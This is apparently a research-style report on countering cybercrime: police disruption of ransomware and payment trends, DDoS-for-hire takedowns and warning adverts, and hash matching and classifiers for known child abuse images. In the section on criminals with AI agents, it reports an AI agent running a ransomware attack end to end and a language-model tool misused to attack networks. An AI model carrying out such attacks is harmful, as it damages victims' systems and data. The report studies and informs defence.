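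Police have since put more effort into tools that many gangs share. Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024 and expanded a year later, seized servers for "loaders", programs that install other malware on a victim's computer. Also in May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement seized about 2,300 domains that supported Lumma Stealer, a rented program for stealing passwords. Lumma's activity was back near its old level within about two months. Bumblebee, a loader disrupted in May 2024, was circulating again by October, and DanaBot, disrupted in May 2025, returned that November.

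Estimates of the effect on ransomware differ. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* (2025) attributed lower numbers of attacks to operations against access malware. Chainalysis found that disruption had raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks. Monthly figures from Darkweb IQ in the Chainalysis report show that brokers' private offers of network access rose from 725 in May 2025 to 1,127 in June, just after the seizures, then fell to 460 by November. The supply of access clearly didn't fall at once, though the later drop could be a delayed effect of the seizures.

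Police have used similar methods against services that rent out attacks on websites, where researchers have better data on what happened before and after.

### How income fell while attacks rose

Most of the figures on ransomware come from companies that sell security products or help victims respond. The estimates below, for the last two full years, are from Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing. The payment shares come from Chainalysis data reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the victim count comes from eCrime.ch, which tracks leak sites.

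| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total ransom payments | $892 million | $820 million |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28.8% |
| Victims claimed on leak sites | – | 50% more than in 2024 |

Ransom income equals the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment. If attacks rose by half and the share who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, the number of payments fell by about a third. Total income fell by only 8%, so the average payment must have risen by about 36%. The median payment rose much more, to nearly five times its earlier level, which suggests that many of the payments that disappeared were small.

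Attacks have kept rising since. Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, along with 117 active gangs. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks that quarter, also a record, as Coker (2026) reported in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

The share of victims who paid stayed low. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) put it at about 23%, down from 85% in 2019. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, found in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of its third-quarter cases ended without a payment. Its median payment was $400,000, far above Chainalysis's median. Coveware counts only its own clients' payments, while Chainalysis counts any payment it can trace.

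The main exception is Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. The full survey covered 2,158 leaders at organisations hit by ransomware, in 17 countries and with 100 to 5,000 employees. Coveware's figure also includes victims whose data was copied but who could carry on working, so the two rates are less contradictory than they look. A fall in the overall rate may partly reflect more attacks that only steal data.

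Official data also show a fall in ransomware income. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, compiles reports that banks and other financial firms must file. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), FinCEN found that ransomware payments rose 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023 and then dropped in 2024. This count excludes unreported payments, but it doesn't depend on a security company's clients.

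Less income for criminals doesn't necessarily mean less harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year.

### Why fewer victims pay

Missing data explain part of the decline. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million, then raised the estimate to $892 million as it identified more criminal accounts. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million for the same reason, so the 8% fall may disappear. But missing payments are unlikely to explain why income didn't grow with attacks. If the share of victims who paid and the average payment had both stayed the same, 50% more attacks would have brought in about $1.34 billion, which is $520 million more than the current count. The revision for 2024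 added only $79 million.

The attack count has problems too, because gangs sometimes repost old victims, copy names from other gangs' sites or make false claims. If a third of the 2025 claims were duplicates or false and none of the 2024 claims were, attacks didn't rise. But Coveware's payment rate, which doesn't depend on leak sites or on tracing cryptocurrency, has also fallen.

Backups are another likely cause, because a company that can restore its files doesn't need to buy a decryption key. Arete, a firm that helps victims respond, told Chainalysis that better backups and software that catches intruders early were reducing payments. *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026), from the Thai government's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, links better recovery from backups to the gangs' move towards data theft.

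Backups can't prevent criminals from publishing stolen data, but victims of data theft have also stopped paying. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how one gang, CL0P, repeatedly exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used products to steal data from many organisations at once.

| CL0P campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share who paid |
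|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases |

The MOVEit campaign probably still had more payers than either earlier campaign, because its size made up for the lower payment rate. A rate of 2.5% among 2,000 to 3,000 organisations gives 50 to 75 payers, compared with about 25 for Accellion. By 2024, a larger campaign no longer made up for the lower rate. In 2025, CL0P stole sensitive business data through Oracle software, and victims generally couldn't tell what it had taken. Coveware would once have expected many to pay under those conditions, but this campaign had one of the lowest payment levels of any by the gang.

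In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced extortion over data theft alone paid. Coveware thinks organisations have learned how little paying achieves. It doesn't remove the legal duty to report the breach, and nobody can check whether the criminals deleted the data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that police found stolen data on LockBit's servers that the gang had promised to delete.

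The seizures may therefore have done more to discourage payment than to reduce attacks. They can't have started the decline in payment, because Chainalysis's payment share was already falling from 2022 to 2023, before police acted against LockBit. But LockBit's broken promises gave every later victim a reason to refuse to pay. The seizures also scattered affiliates among small gangs, some with software so poor that victims could recover their files for free.

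A shift to smaller victims fits the data less well. The founder of eCrime.ch told Chainalysis that gangs were targeting small and medium-sized firms because they expected such firms to pay faster. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies that brought lower demands and above-average payment rates. More attacks like these should raise the payment rate and lower the typical payment, but Chainalysis found that the rate fell and the typical payment rose. Small firms that never answer the criminals could still explain some of the drop in the rate.

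### Insurance, sanctions and payment bans

Paying a ransom can be sensible for one victim and bad for everyone else. A hospital that would lose $10 million during a long shutdown has a strong reason to pay $1 million for a decryption key, but the payment helps fund attacks on other hospitals. This is the main argument for governments and insurers to influence whether victims pay.

Insurers can require tested backups and stronger sign-in before they sell a policy, which makes customers less dependent on the criminals to recover their data. But a policy that reimburses ransoms also makes paying easier. The effect on total ransom payments therefore depends on which conditions customers meet and what the insurer covers.

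The US Treasury can penalise an American company for paying a sanctioned gang even if the company didn't know who would receive the money. It sanctioned LockBit's leader in May 2024, which gave victims a legal reason not to pay. A gang can respond by changing its name, as Evil Corp did after the Treasury sanctioned it in 2019. Governments have also sanctioned web hosts that serve criminals. In 2025 these included Zservers, which had links to LockBit, and Aeza Group, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Changing names may help a host less than a gang, because a host has a fixed business and other customers to lose.

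North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies to pay ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban that would also cover operators of critical infrastructure. Like the threat of prosecution, a ban deters criminals only if they find it credible. They may also move to organisations outside the ban, or keep attacking everyone because they can't easily tell which victims it covers.

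Public bodies are a difficult place to start a ban on ransom payments. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local governments whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, well above the average for all victims. A ban could therefore deprive criminals of a lot of income, but many of these governments apparently saw no better way to recover. Those without working backups would lose one of their few options for recovering their files. The worst-prepared might pay in secret, which would make police investigations harder and the payment data less complete.

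Backups may become more important again. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption because it puts more pressure on victims than a threat to publish data.

### Criminals with AI agents

By 2026, criminals were using AI to run attacks as well as to write malware. In July, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, billed as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). AI also helps small teams. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest ransomware operations, showed that about nine people ran it using tools they had built with AI help.

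It is unclear how common this is. In a survey of 1,200 professionals by the security company Semperis, 84% of the ransomware victims said attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). But as with phishing, victims often can't tell whether attackers used AI, and even investigators who examine an attack closely can struggle to work out what the AI did.

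In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes a ransomware attack on a group of British schools. The security company Bitdefender investigated and inferred from the attack's timing that a person was choosing the tasks while a language model handled the retries. After a command failed, the next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much of it had changed, and a person would probably need longer for a complete rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, which suggested that a person was deciding what to do next. The investigators couldn't identify the model or rule out that someone was copying text to and from a chatbot.

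Baciu found nothing new in the attacker's tools. Most were ordinary programs that come with Windows, and the attacker used them to connect the schools' separate networks. Such connections are rare, so an administrator could easily set up an alert for them. Known defences therefore still applied, but the schools suffered the attack anyway.

AI tools can also spread like the leaked malware kits. ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to test networks for weaknesses, came out in July 2026, and criminals were misusing it by August. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition remained available, according to an FBI alert that the Salina Post reprinted in *FBI warning* (2026). By one count, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen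 after the removal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports this count and cautions that some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

The clearest change is in speed. The FBI alert describes intruders who gained privileged access to a network less than three hours after first targeting it. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

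The evidence on whether defences held is mixed. The monthly number of victims listed on leak sites was nearly 80% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI may have contributed, as may cheaper access and the growing number of gangs. At least one gang also inflated the 2026 count by posting a batch of old cases. Payment rates, however, stayed near their record low, which makes sense because a faster break-in doesn't make a criminal's promise to delete data any more believable.

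Much of the defensive advice is familiar. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" as the administration's term for AI, advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and replace permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones. It also recommends that software automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected computers, and that staff review these actions afterwards. An attack that takes three hours can finish overnight, before anyone reads the alert. Automatic isolation will sometimes lock out legitimate users, so a hospital would need to decide in advance which machines the software can safely disconnect without staff approval.

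## DDoS attacks for hire: arrests, seizures and warnings

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. In a distributed attack, or DDoS, the traffic comes from many machines at once. Websites called "booters" or "stressers" sell these attacks to people with no technical skill, usually by monthly subscription. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) gives $10 to $20 as a typical price for a month of attacks that can disrupt a home connection or an unprotected website.

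Police believe most booter customers are minors. Some knock opponents out of online games, and others disrupt exams at their school. Operators advertise booters as tools for testing a customer's own servers, and many buyers wrongly think using them is legal. Most booters earn little, but one called vDOS reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years.

Researchers have unusually good data on this trade, and nothing comparable for ransomware. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers, which send the victim far more data than the booter sent them. Researchers run decoys that look like these servers and record each request without passing it on. Each request contains the victim's address, so researchers can count attacks by week and country without relying on victims to report them. About three-quarters of booters also publish a running total of their attacks as advertising. Arrests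 and seizures have exact dates, so researchers can check whether the counts changed just afterwards.

### Certainty, speed and severity

The theory of deterrence, which the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria set out in 1764, holds that the threat of punishment prevents more crime when the punishment is certain, quick and severe. Criminologists give certainty the most weight. A 10% chance of 10 days in custody should therefore deter more people than a 1% chance of 100 days, although both come to one expected day. People about to commit a crime seldom expect to be caught and often don't know the likely sentence, so a longer one changes little for them. They find it much harder to ignore a police visit to a friend. Delay also weakens the threat, because a sentence that arrives years later feels remote.

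In the 2010s, booter customers had little reason to expect punishment. The leaked vDOS database listed tens of thousands of users, while an international operation in December 2016 led to the arrest of 34 customers. Prosecution was also slow. Police arrested an American for running a booter called LizardStresser in October 2016, and a court sentenced him to three months in prison in March 2018.

### What followed arrests, sentences and closures

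Collier and colleagues had five years of data from decoy servers and modelled the period from June 2016 to April 2019, when attacks were growing steadily. Their regression, a type suited to counts that vary a lot, has roughly this form:

log(expected attacks in a week) = baseline + 0.010 × week number + effect of the month + effect of any intervention

The 0.010 means attacks grew by about 1% a week, or around two-thirds a year. The monthly terms account for the rise in attacks during school holidays. Collier and colleagues then looked for periods when attacks fell significantly below the level the model predicted, and found five. Each began around the time of a well-known event.

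| Event | Estimated change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over vDOS (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the biggest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences an author of the Mirai malware, amid other police actions (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
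| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

Court sentences had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. The largest drop coincided with the Mirai sentence, but other events may have disrupted the market at the time. After the vDOS sentence, attacks fell by 20% in Britain but barely changed in the United States. In April 2017, a British teenager was sentenced to 24 months for running Titaniumstresser, a service reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, but none of the five drops coincided with that sentence. This fits the usual finding that the severity of punishment does little to deter crime.

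Closing many points of sale at once seems to have worked better than closing one. HackForums closed the main place where customers compared booters after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three biggest booters, and growth didn't resume until the following March, when one of the two came back under a similar name.

Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then looked for events that could explain them, and there were so many police actions that some would match by chance. The HackForums drop also lasted through the December 2016 arrests of customers, which may have prolonged it. But differences between countries make coincidence less likely. The Webstresser seizure had no significant effect on attacks against Russia, where a booter operator has little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled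 for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### The same seizures seen from the network

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the December 2018 seizures in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), using traffic records from two internet providers and a large exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. To learn what booter traffic looks like, they bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters. Ordinary subscriptions produced up to 7 gigabits per second. They paid $178.84 for a premium plan advertised at 80 gigabits per second or more, but it delivered about 20, which is still enough to take down many websites.

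After the seizures, requests to the servers that booters abuse fell sharply. At one provider, requests to a common type of server fell to 40% of the previous month's level. But neither the traffic from those servers to victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One seized booter moved to a domain that had been registered six months earlier and kept in reserve, and customers' old logins still worked there. Within three days it was again among the world's million most popular websites.

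The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Decoy servers record requests, and Kopp and colleagues also saw a large drop in requests. The studies also used different baselines. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizures with the same period afterwards, without adjusting for the usual holiday rise.

Another problem with that comparison is that attacks were already 40% below trend for the eight weeks before the seizures, according to the model by Collier and colleagues. If the trend level was 100 throughout, there were 60 attacks before the seizures and 68 after, so a simple before-and-after comparison would find no reduction. The 32% estimate therefore assumes that attacks would have returned to trend in late December without the seizures, which nobody can check. The booters' own counters give some independent support, since they show a large drop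 immediately after the seizures.

### Warning adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain and the United States, using an index that set both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the British trend had a slope of 3.2 and the American trend a slope of 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. Growth in attacks on Britain resumed a few months after the campaign.

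Collier and colleagues think the market depended on a shared belief that booting is harmless and effectively legal, and that the adverts worked by undermining this belief among newcomers rather than by making customers recalculate their risks. This is compatible with the idea that certainty of punishment matters, because someone who thinks an act is legal sees no chance of being punished for it.

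Police elsewhere copied the idea, with less success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden during 2021 and 2022. They compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns.

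"No significant effect" doesn't rule out a large effect here. The estimate for Denmark was a fall of 27%, but given its standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about half to a rise of 12%. Moneva and Leukfeldt also removed comparison countries whose earlier trends didn't match, which left only three or four for each campaign. The Portuguese result also depends on the method. Attacks on Portugal were higher in most weeks than in the week before the campaign, because that week was unusually quiet.

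Several differences could explain why the British adverts looked so much better:

- The National Crime Agency was also visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them, so the adverts may not deserve all the credit. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest this themselves.
- The British adverts were all about DDoS attacks and the law. Five of the seven later campaigns also covered other kinds of hacking, and some adverts appealed to social disapproval instead of the law.
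- National adverts reach only attackers in that country. In one booter's leaked records, 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from the Netherlands. At that rate, adverts that stopped a quarter of Dutch attackers would reduce attacks on the country by only 12%.
- The British result may have been partly luck. It rests on one campaign and one comparison country, and the adverts received just 517 clicks in January 2018, their first full month.

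The last explanation deserves considerable weight, because the later study used the same source of attack data and couldn't reproduce the result. The adverts are still cheap enough that even a small effect might justify them. Clicks typically cost $1–3, so the 4,457 clicks in the first Dutch campaign would have cost roughly $4,500 to $13,000. In Norway, Google ended the police campaign early for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

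### Two waves of seizures

In December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began a much larger round of Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* covers this round and another in May 2023. The researchers used about 47 million attack records from two networks of decoys and the security company Netscout, along with the published totals of 207 booters. Police also redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted, so they could see who was still trying to visit. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies and none through the anonymity network Tor, which suggests most customers were inexperienced.

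| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | 20–40% fewer, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

The size of the first effect varies by dataset. The regression coefficients correspond to a fall of 13% in the booters' own totals and 43% in one of the decoy networks. In Netscout's data, the fall was significant only for the type of attack that booters favour, which made up about a quarter of the attacks it recorded. These figures may be too high, because in two of the four datasets attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there were no comparable seizures.

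The second wave was smaller, targeting 11 booters. Nine of them had already lost a domain in December and come back, so the first wave had driven out many of the less committed operators. Those who remained were better prepared. The nine took a median of one hour to get a site running after registering a new domain. The operators also relied less on American companies, as the share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

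Booters that returned quickly on new domains received 80–90% fewer visits than they had on their old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, had survived both waves and kept growing at about their earlier rate. The recovery came from various small new sites.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters and warned the people who signed up. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded within a week of the peak. Their main purpose was to make customers distrust every booter, which is difficult to measure. But posts on HackForums show that by 2023, more users were worried about arrest and far fewer claimed that booting was legal than five years earlier, when they had mostly mocked the skills of British police.

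### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Police have continued with seizures and warnings. In December 2024, the National Crime Agency announced that 15 countries had seized 27 platforms and arrested three administrators. The agency launched new Google adverts the same day. In May 2025, Polish police arrested four administrators while American authorities seized nine domains. According to the US Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, several of the four had run sites that the department had previously seized.

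The April 2026 round went further in pursuing customers. Paganini's *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) reports that police seized 53 domains, made four arrests and began warning about 75,000 users they had identified. The seized databases contained more than three million accounts. Even counting those that must be duplicates or inactive, police identified about one user for every 40 accounts, a far higher rate than the 34 arrests of 2016 could have achieved. A warning is mild, but it shows customers that police have identified them. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) adds that, in the same "prevention phase", police removed more than 100 web addresses from search results and posted warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay.

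In September 2026, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, a DDoS-for-hire service that had already lost a domain in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the service had more than 550,000 users, and *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attacks. Over eight years, the United States had seized more than 100 domains connected to such services but charged only 12 people.

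None of these figures shows whether attacks fell, and measuring that has become harder. After the 2018 seizures, the booters' own attack totals started growing again while the decoy counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues attribute the difference to booters switching to botnets, which send traffic directly to the victim, bypassing the decoys. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities seized infrastructure behind four large botnets built for DDoS attacks. Large attacks continued, and one in August disrupted several Norwegian government services for more than a day.

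### Whether repeated disruption is worthwhile

The argument against seizures is that the trade mostly moves elsewhere. Kopp and colleagues found that the number of booter domains grew over their study period despite the 2018 operation. They argue that seizing the websites isn't enough while the servers that amplify the attacks remain online. NightmareStresser's four extra years and the repeat offenders in Poland also support this argument.

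In *Taking Down Booters*, on Light Blue Touchpaper, some of the researchers behind *Assessing the Aftermath* defend repeated takedowns. They don't expect to eliminate booters, but they think even short disruptions are useful during school holidays and at Christmas. They would also count it as a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers.

The direct benefit of a seizure is modest. A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks, or about 3.5% of a year's total. Four such operations a year would prevent 14% if each worked as well as the first, but the second wave suggests they wouldn't. The HackForums closure prevented about twice as many attacks as one such seizure and took only a phone call. Some of its users moved to a replacement forum, though, which had almost 800 members when it closed in 2018.

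Payment firms have also had some success. When PayPal closed accounts connected to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, though vDOS probably stayed profitable. A teenager who wants to win a game may give up if the booter is hard to find or pay for, even if a determined attacker could get past the same obstacles in an afternoon. The best argument for repeated seizures is therefore that they keep casual customers away. Police can strengthen that effect by removing booters from search results and warning people who have already signed up.

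## Known child abuse images: matching by hash

A photograph of child sexual abuse can circulate for decades after the abuse. As with leaked malware, everyone who downloads it has a complete copy. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that collects reports from technology companies, has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. This repetition gives defenders an advantage, because once somebody has identified an image, software can recognise it when it reappears.

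### From one photograph to a shared list

The process has five steps:

1. An analyst looks at the image and confirms that it shows child sexual abuse. NCMEC's analysts review each image at least three times before sharing its code. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, also grades the severity of the abuse, and a separate team checks the grades.
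2. Software computes a hash, a short code, from the image. Companies can then exchange codes without exchanging the photographs.
3. The code goes onto a list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives 3,224,085 hashes, available to 54 subscribing members. Victims can also submit hashes of their own images through separate services.
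4. When a user uploads an image, the platform computes its hash and compares it with the list.
5. If the codes match, the platform can block the upload and report it. American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. NCMEC passes the reports to police, mostly abroad, since 77% of the reports in 2025 involved users outside the United States.

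### How software recognises an altered copy

A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes. It almost never produces a false match, but it misses a copy that a website has resized.

A perceptual hash instead records the rough pattern of light and dark, which survives small changes to the image. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, turns the image grey, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness varies in each part. The European Commission calls it the most widely used hashing tool. It is free, but its licence allows companies to use it only for detecting child sexual abuse. In 2019 Facebook published an alternative called PDQ, which anyone can download. PDQ gives each image a 256-bit code.

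To compare two PDQ codes, software counts the bits that differ. The platform chooses a threshold and treats any pair at or below it as a match. Here is a toy version with eight bits, in which the known image has the code 10110010:

| Upload | Code | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10110010 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 10110011 | 1 |
| Heavily edited copy | 10010111 | 3 |
| Unrelated beach photo | 11100110 | 3 |

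No threshold classifies all four images correctly. With a threshold of 1, the platform blocks the exact and resized copies but misses the edited one, and raising the threshold to 3 catches the edited copy but also blocks somebody's beach photo.

Longer codes make accidental matches much rarer. Two unrelated PDQ codes differ in about 128 bits on average, and Meta suggests counting two codes as a match only if they differ in about 30 bits or fewer. If one innocent image in 10 million still matched by accident, a service with a billion uploads a day would get 100 false matches daily, which is few enough for staff to check.

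People can also alter an image to avoid a match. Hash-matching therefore works best against people who repost files with little or no change.

### How much of the material is repeats

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. About 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos were unique. The other 34.5 million, about 62% of the images and videos combined, were repeats.

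That percentage doesn't show how much of the abuse material in circulation is already known. Companies that search with hash lists find mostly known images, so known images are probably overrepresented in their reports. On the other hand, a file can be unique among the year's reports and still be old.

In a trial, an IWF tool that checks uploads scanned 12.6 million items and found 16,339 matches, about one in 770, according to IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report*.

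Removing material that is already online takes longer than blocking an upload. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average. British hosts were faster, removing the material within 24 hours for 88% of the IWF's notices, and in one case within a minute. But Britain hosted only 951 of the 310,437 web addresses that the IWF acted on, or 0.3%, while Bulgaria hosted 28%. These removal times start when the host receives the notice, as the IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* explains, so they leave out the time the image was online before anyone found it.

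### What is known about the effects

The clearest evidence that scanning matters is a drop in reports after its legality came into doubt. In late 2020, European privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which unintentionally left companies unsure whether scanning was still lawful. Reports from services in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to IWF's *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026).

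This shows that scanning produces a large share of the reports, but it doesn't show how much abuse scanning prevents. Both the IWF and NCMEC's *Data Insights* caution against using report counts to measure abuse.

A second lapse could have provided a better test. The exemption that made scanning lawful expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would carry on scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). The EU restored the exemption in July.

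Nobody seems to have measured how much hash matching reduces how often people see victims' images, which is the effect that matters most to many victims. Some users will take a blocked image to another site, and researchers have no tool for counting private image-sharing like the decoy servers they use to count DDoS attacks.

The IWF's data on websites suggest that removed material often reappears at another address. Operators quickly repost it on domains they registered in advance, or keep a site's name and change the ending of its address. In 2025, the IWF counted 514 such changes, 74% more than the year before, across 133 site names. A hash list can help more than removing a single page because any participating host can use it to block the same image at its next address.

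Scanning may also lead police to people who are abusing children now. In 2025, NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. If even a small fraction of these led to a rescue, that could justify a lot of scanning, but this figure doesn't measure rescues. More than 10% of companies' reports didn't contain enough information to determine where the offence occurred.

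Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against scanning. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he writes that the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) could not connect scanning to convictions and found the available data "insufficient" to judge whether scanning was proportionate. This is a fair objection to making the exemption permanent on the present evidence. It doesn't show that scanning produces no convictions, since a country can fail to record which tip began a case.

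### AI and images that nobody has seen before

A hash list covers only images that someone has already found and checked. Once a photograph is on the list, platforms can block every later upload of it, even if an offender shares it 1,000 times. The list blocks none of the uploads if the offender instead uses AI to make 1,000 different images and shares each of them once.

AI images are still a small share of the abuse images the IWF finds. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 realistic ones in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) counts 6,310 in those six months, more than in all of 2025.

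That comparison is skewed because 2025 was a low year for AI images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024. This implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them images, since AI videos grew more than 260-fold to 3,443 in 2025. AI images therefore fell by about a third that year. But in early 2026, the IWF found AI images at nearly twice the 2024 rate. Its counts also depend on where its analysts look, and it warns against treating them as a measure of global prevalence.

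The American figures look far more dramatic. NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the last total:

| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon AI Services found in training data | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise engaging with an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
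| Users uploading a file and a text prompt to try to generate abuse images | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Unclear | Over 133,000 |

Nearly three-quarters of the reports therefore came from companies checking the data they use to train AI. These reports concern what the companies had collected, not what people were making with AI, and Amazon's contained nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. About 182,000 reports, or an eighth of the total, concerned users who had, made or tried to make AI abuse images.

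Platforms also overlook AI images among the files they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies flagged just over 11,000. Police need to know which images are AI-generated so they can tell whether there is an unidentified child to look for. AI images are also getting harder to recognise. The IWF's analysts used to identify them by their polished look, but in 2025 they saw many that were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs.

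Once an analyst has confirmed a realistic AI image, the IWF adds its hash to the same list it uses for photographs, and platforms can block copies of it. Some of these images show real children who were abused years ago. Even if all the old photographs are on the list, their hashes are of little use for detecting a new AI image of the same child.

### Classifiers for unseen images

Companies use classifiers to find abuse images that aren't on any list of known ones. A developer trains the software on abuse images and innocent ones, and it then scores each new image by how likely it is to show abuse. The platform chooses the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer. A lower cutoff catches more abuse images but also flags more innocent ones, such as holiday photos.

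The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its scanning proposal cited figures from Thorn, an American charity that builds a classifier to detect abuse images. At one setting, 99.9% of the images the classifier flagged showed abuse, and it found 80% of the abuse images in the test set. The 99.9% figure depends on how common abuse images were in that set.

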